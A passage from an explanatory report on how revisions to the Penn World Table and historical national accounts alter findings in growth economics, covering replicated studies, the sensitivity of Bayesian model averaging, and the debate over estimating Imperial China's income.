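| 29 years | 1.51% | 1.08 points |

Yearly revisions were five times as large as revisions to long averages. But even over 29 years, the standard deviation of the revisions was more than two thirds of the average growth rate, so averaging over a long period doesn't make a single country's figure reliable.

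Revisions were larger for small countries and for years further from the price survey. The table already included a quality grade for each country, and nearly all the large changes were in the 147 countries graded C or D rather than the 32 graded A or B. The researchers say in a summary on the economics website VoxEU that users had largely ignored the grades. An agent that copies the incomes into a new dataset should copy the grades too.

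Most of the changes in growth rates came from the way the table's makers merged and spliced national figures, not from governments correcting their statistics. A dataset's provenance therefore needs to include these processing steps as well as the original source.

Johnson and colleagues then repeated 13 influential studies with the newer data. The findings hardly changed in nine studies and changed substantially in four. Three of those four findings failed in different ways.

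Ramey and Ramey found in 1995 that countries with more volatile growth grew more slowly. The effect was −0.177 and highly significant in the original data, but far from significant in version 6.2. Revised growth rates only partly explain the change, because the newer test also covered 74 countries instead of 92. When Johnson and colleagues removed the missing countries from the old data, the effect was already barely significant.

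Jones and Olken used the unexpected deaths of national leaders to test whether leaders affect growth. With version 6.1, the deaths affected growth in autocracies but not in democracies. With version 6.2, the pattern reversed. The broader finding, that a leader's death affects growth in the same year, remained significant across all countries. A policymaker could still conclude that leaders affect growth, but not that they affect it more in autocracies.

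Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik had identified 82 periods in which a country's growth accelerated and stayed high. Only 65 of these qualified with the newer data, and 18 new ones appeared. India's acceleration in 1982 was among the 17 that dropped out. The definition required growth of at least 3.5% a year for seven years, so a revision from 3.6% to 3.4% would remove a period from the list.

Johnson and colleagues picked 13 influential papers whose data they could obtain and whose main results they could reproduce, and they tested only those results. Nine of the 13 survived, which is encouraging, but the sample wasn't random, so this doesn't mean that 69% of all growth research would survive.

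### The causes of growth change with the data

Researchers have proposed dozens of reasons why some countries' economies grow faster than others, but there are too few countries to test them all in one regression. Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, examined a popular solution called Bayesian model averaging. A computer runs regressions with many combinations of possible causes and gives each combination a probability based on how well it fits the data. The probability that a cause belongs in the explanation is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations that include it.

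Earlier researchers had applied the method to 67 possible causes of growth between 1960 and 1996 in 88 countries, using version 6.0 of the table. They called a cause robust if its probability exceeded about 10%. Ciccone and Jarociński repeated the analysis with versions 6.1 and 6.2. Of the 23 causes that were robust with at least one of these two versions, 13 were robust with only one.

| Probability that the cause matters | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
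|---|---|---|---|
| Price of investment goods | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57% | 70% | 5% |
| Fertility | 3% | Below 18% | 91% |

A government that relied on version 6.1 might have tried to make machinery cheaper, but version 6.2 would have given it almost no reason to do so and strong reason to look at birth rates.

The growth rates themselves had changed much less. Rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 had a correlation of 93.3%. The method exaggerates small differences, because each combination's probability is proportional to

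(sum of squared errors)^(−N/2)

where N is the number of countries. With 88 countries, the exponent is −44. If a revision reduces the errors of every combination containing one cause by just 1.5%, that cause becomes almost twice as probable relative to the others (0.985⁻⁴⁴ ≈ 1.94).

Some of the disagreement could also come from the number of countries covered, which fell from 88 in version 6.0 to 84 and then 79. To isolate the effect of small errors, Ciccone and Jarociński added random noise to the growth rates in version 6.1 and repeated the analysis 30 times. The altered rates had a correlation of about 98% with the originals. Even so, in an average run, the probabilities of two of the seven leading causes changed by more than 40 percentage points. Almost half of the 67 causes passed the robustness test in some runs and failed it in others.

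This result limits what researchers can conclude from the greater stability of long averages. Ciccone and Jarociński used growth over 36 years, and the rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 were closely correlated, but the two versions still gave different results for more than half of the robust causes. *Growth regressions and data revisions in Penn World Tables* (2011) also warns that revisions may still affect studies of long-run averages. Choosing one explanation from many candidates requires much more accurate data than testing one proposed in advance.

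### Can anyone estimate the income of Imperial China?

Researchers who revise the Penn World Table have modern statistics to work from, but economic historians disagree about whether such statistics are possible at all for Imperial China. The question matters to the debate over the "Great Divergence", from which the White House report on AI took its title. One group argues that living standards in China and Western Europe were similar until the late 18th century. Others use estimates of GDP per head to argue that Europe pulled ahead earlier, because of differences in its institutions.

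Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li published a series for China that runs from 980 to 1850. In *The Kuznetsian Paradigm for the Study of Modern Economic History*, a London School of Economics working paper, Deng and O'Brien (2021) argue that the sources can't support it. Except for those of the Qing, the last dynasty, most dynasties' administrative records no longer exist, because officials of the next dynasty destroyed them after writing an official history. The records only ever covered some regions, because the imperial state lacked the staff to survey the whole empire and had little need to. Deng and O'Brien conclude that historians lack reliable totals for population, farmland, wages, harvests and trade.

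Those who build the estimates reply that more records survive than critics assume. They also state margins of error, compare their results with other authors' series and grade each type of figure from A ("firm figures") to D ("conjectures"). These good practices make the estimates easier to criticize than a historian's general impression of prosperity. But Deng and O'Brien point out that the estimators graded their own figures, and that a list of sources doesn't show that the numbers in them are right. Comparison with another series also proves little if both use the same records, as happened when Maddison reused older population figures.

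Deng and O'Brien reject the statistics that both sides of the divergence debate use. If they are right, those statistics can't show whether China was as rich as Europe in 1750.

The dispute matters most for dating when Europe pulled ahead, the question historians most want to answer. If European income was rising by 0.2% a year relative to Chinese income, a 20% error in the Chinese level would move the date when Europe overtook China by about 90 years (ln 1.2 ÷ 0.002). That could move it from before the Industrial Revolution to after its start. The same error wouldn't change the conclusion that Britain was far richer than China by 1900, when the gap was much wider.

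### Which findings held up

The cases support only part of the rule that levels, long averages and directions of change always survive revision, while short-run rates, dates and rankings do not.

Growth rates averaged over long periods have changed least under revision. Estimates of British growth differ by only 0.02 percentage points for 1700–1830 as a whole, but by up to 0.21 for shorter periods within it. In the Penn World Table, averaging over 29 years removed most of the revisions, though not for Equatorial Guinea.

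Revisions usually left the direction of a finding unchanged too. British growth accelerated in every version of the accounts. But Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 110 countries in which 13% had positive average growth from 1962 to 1985 in one version of the Penn World Table and negative average growth in another.

Estimates of levels held up worse than the rule predicts. Broadberry and van Leeuwen put Britain's nominal income in 1801 at £348 million, 50% above Deane and Cole's £232 million. For 1851, the two estimates are within 4% of each other. An estimated level is fairly reliable near a year with good data, and much less so when researchers have to project it backwards.

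Dates often moved, sometimes because of a definition rather than new evidence. Economists had long believed that British productivity growth slowed sharply after 1899.

| Growth in labour productivity per year | Estimates from 1982 | Revised estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1856–1873 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 1873–1899 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1899–1913 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

In the revised figures, the main slowdown comes a quarter of a century earlier, after 1873. According to Crafts, this is almost entirely because the older study measured output per worker and the newer one measures output per hour. Both measures are legitimate, and a codebook entry reading only "labour productivity" would allow either. The moralizing-gods study had a similar weakness, because its conclusion about which came first depended on how the researchers dated beliefs that nobody had written down.

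Growth rankings changed between the two versions of the Penn World Table when countries had similar growth rates and stayed the same when the rates were far apart. Botswana was Africa's fastest-growing economy in both versions. South Korea and China were among the world's ten fastest growers in both versions and in the World Bank's and International Monetary Fund's data.

The size of the gap therefore matters at least as much as the type of finding. Suppose one country appears to grow faster than another, and revisions to the two are independent and follow a bell curve with the standard deviations that Johnson and colleagues found. The chance that a revision reverses their order is then:

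| Apparent gap in growth | Growth over one year | Average over 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% | 26% |
| 3 points | 35% | 2% |

With yearly data, even a three-point lead is weak evidence of which country grew faster. Over 29 years, the same lead is fairly reliable, but a one-point lead still has about a one-in-four chance of being reversed. The risk is higher for two small countries with D grades and lower for two with A grades, so forecasters who compare growth rates also need the quality grades.
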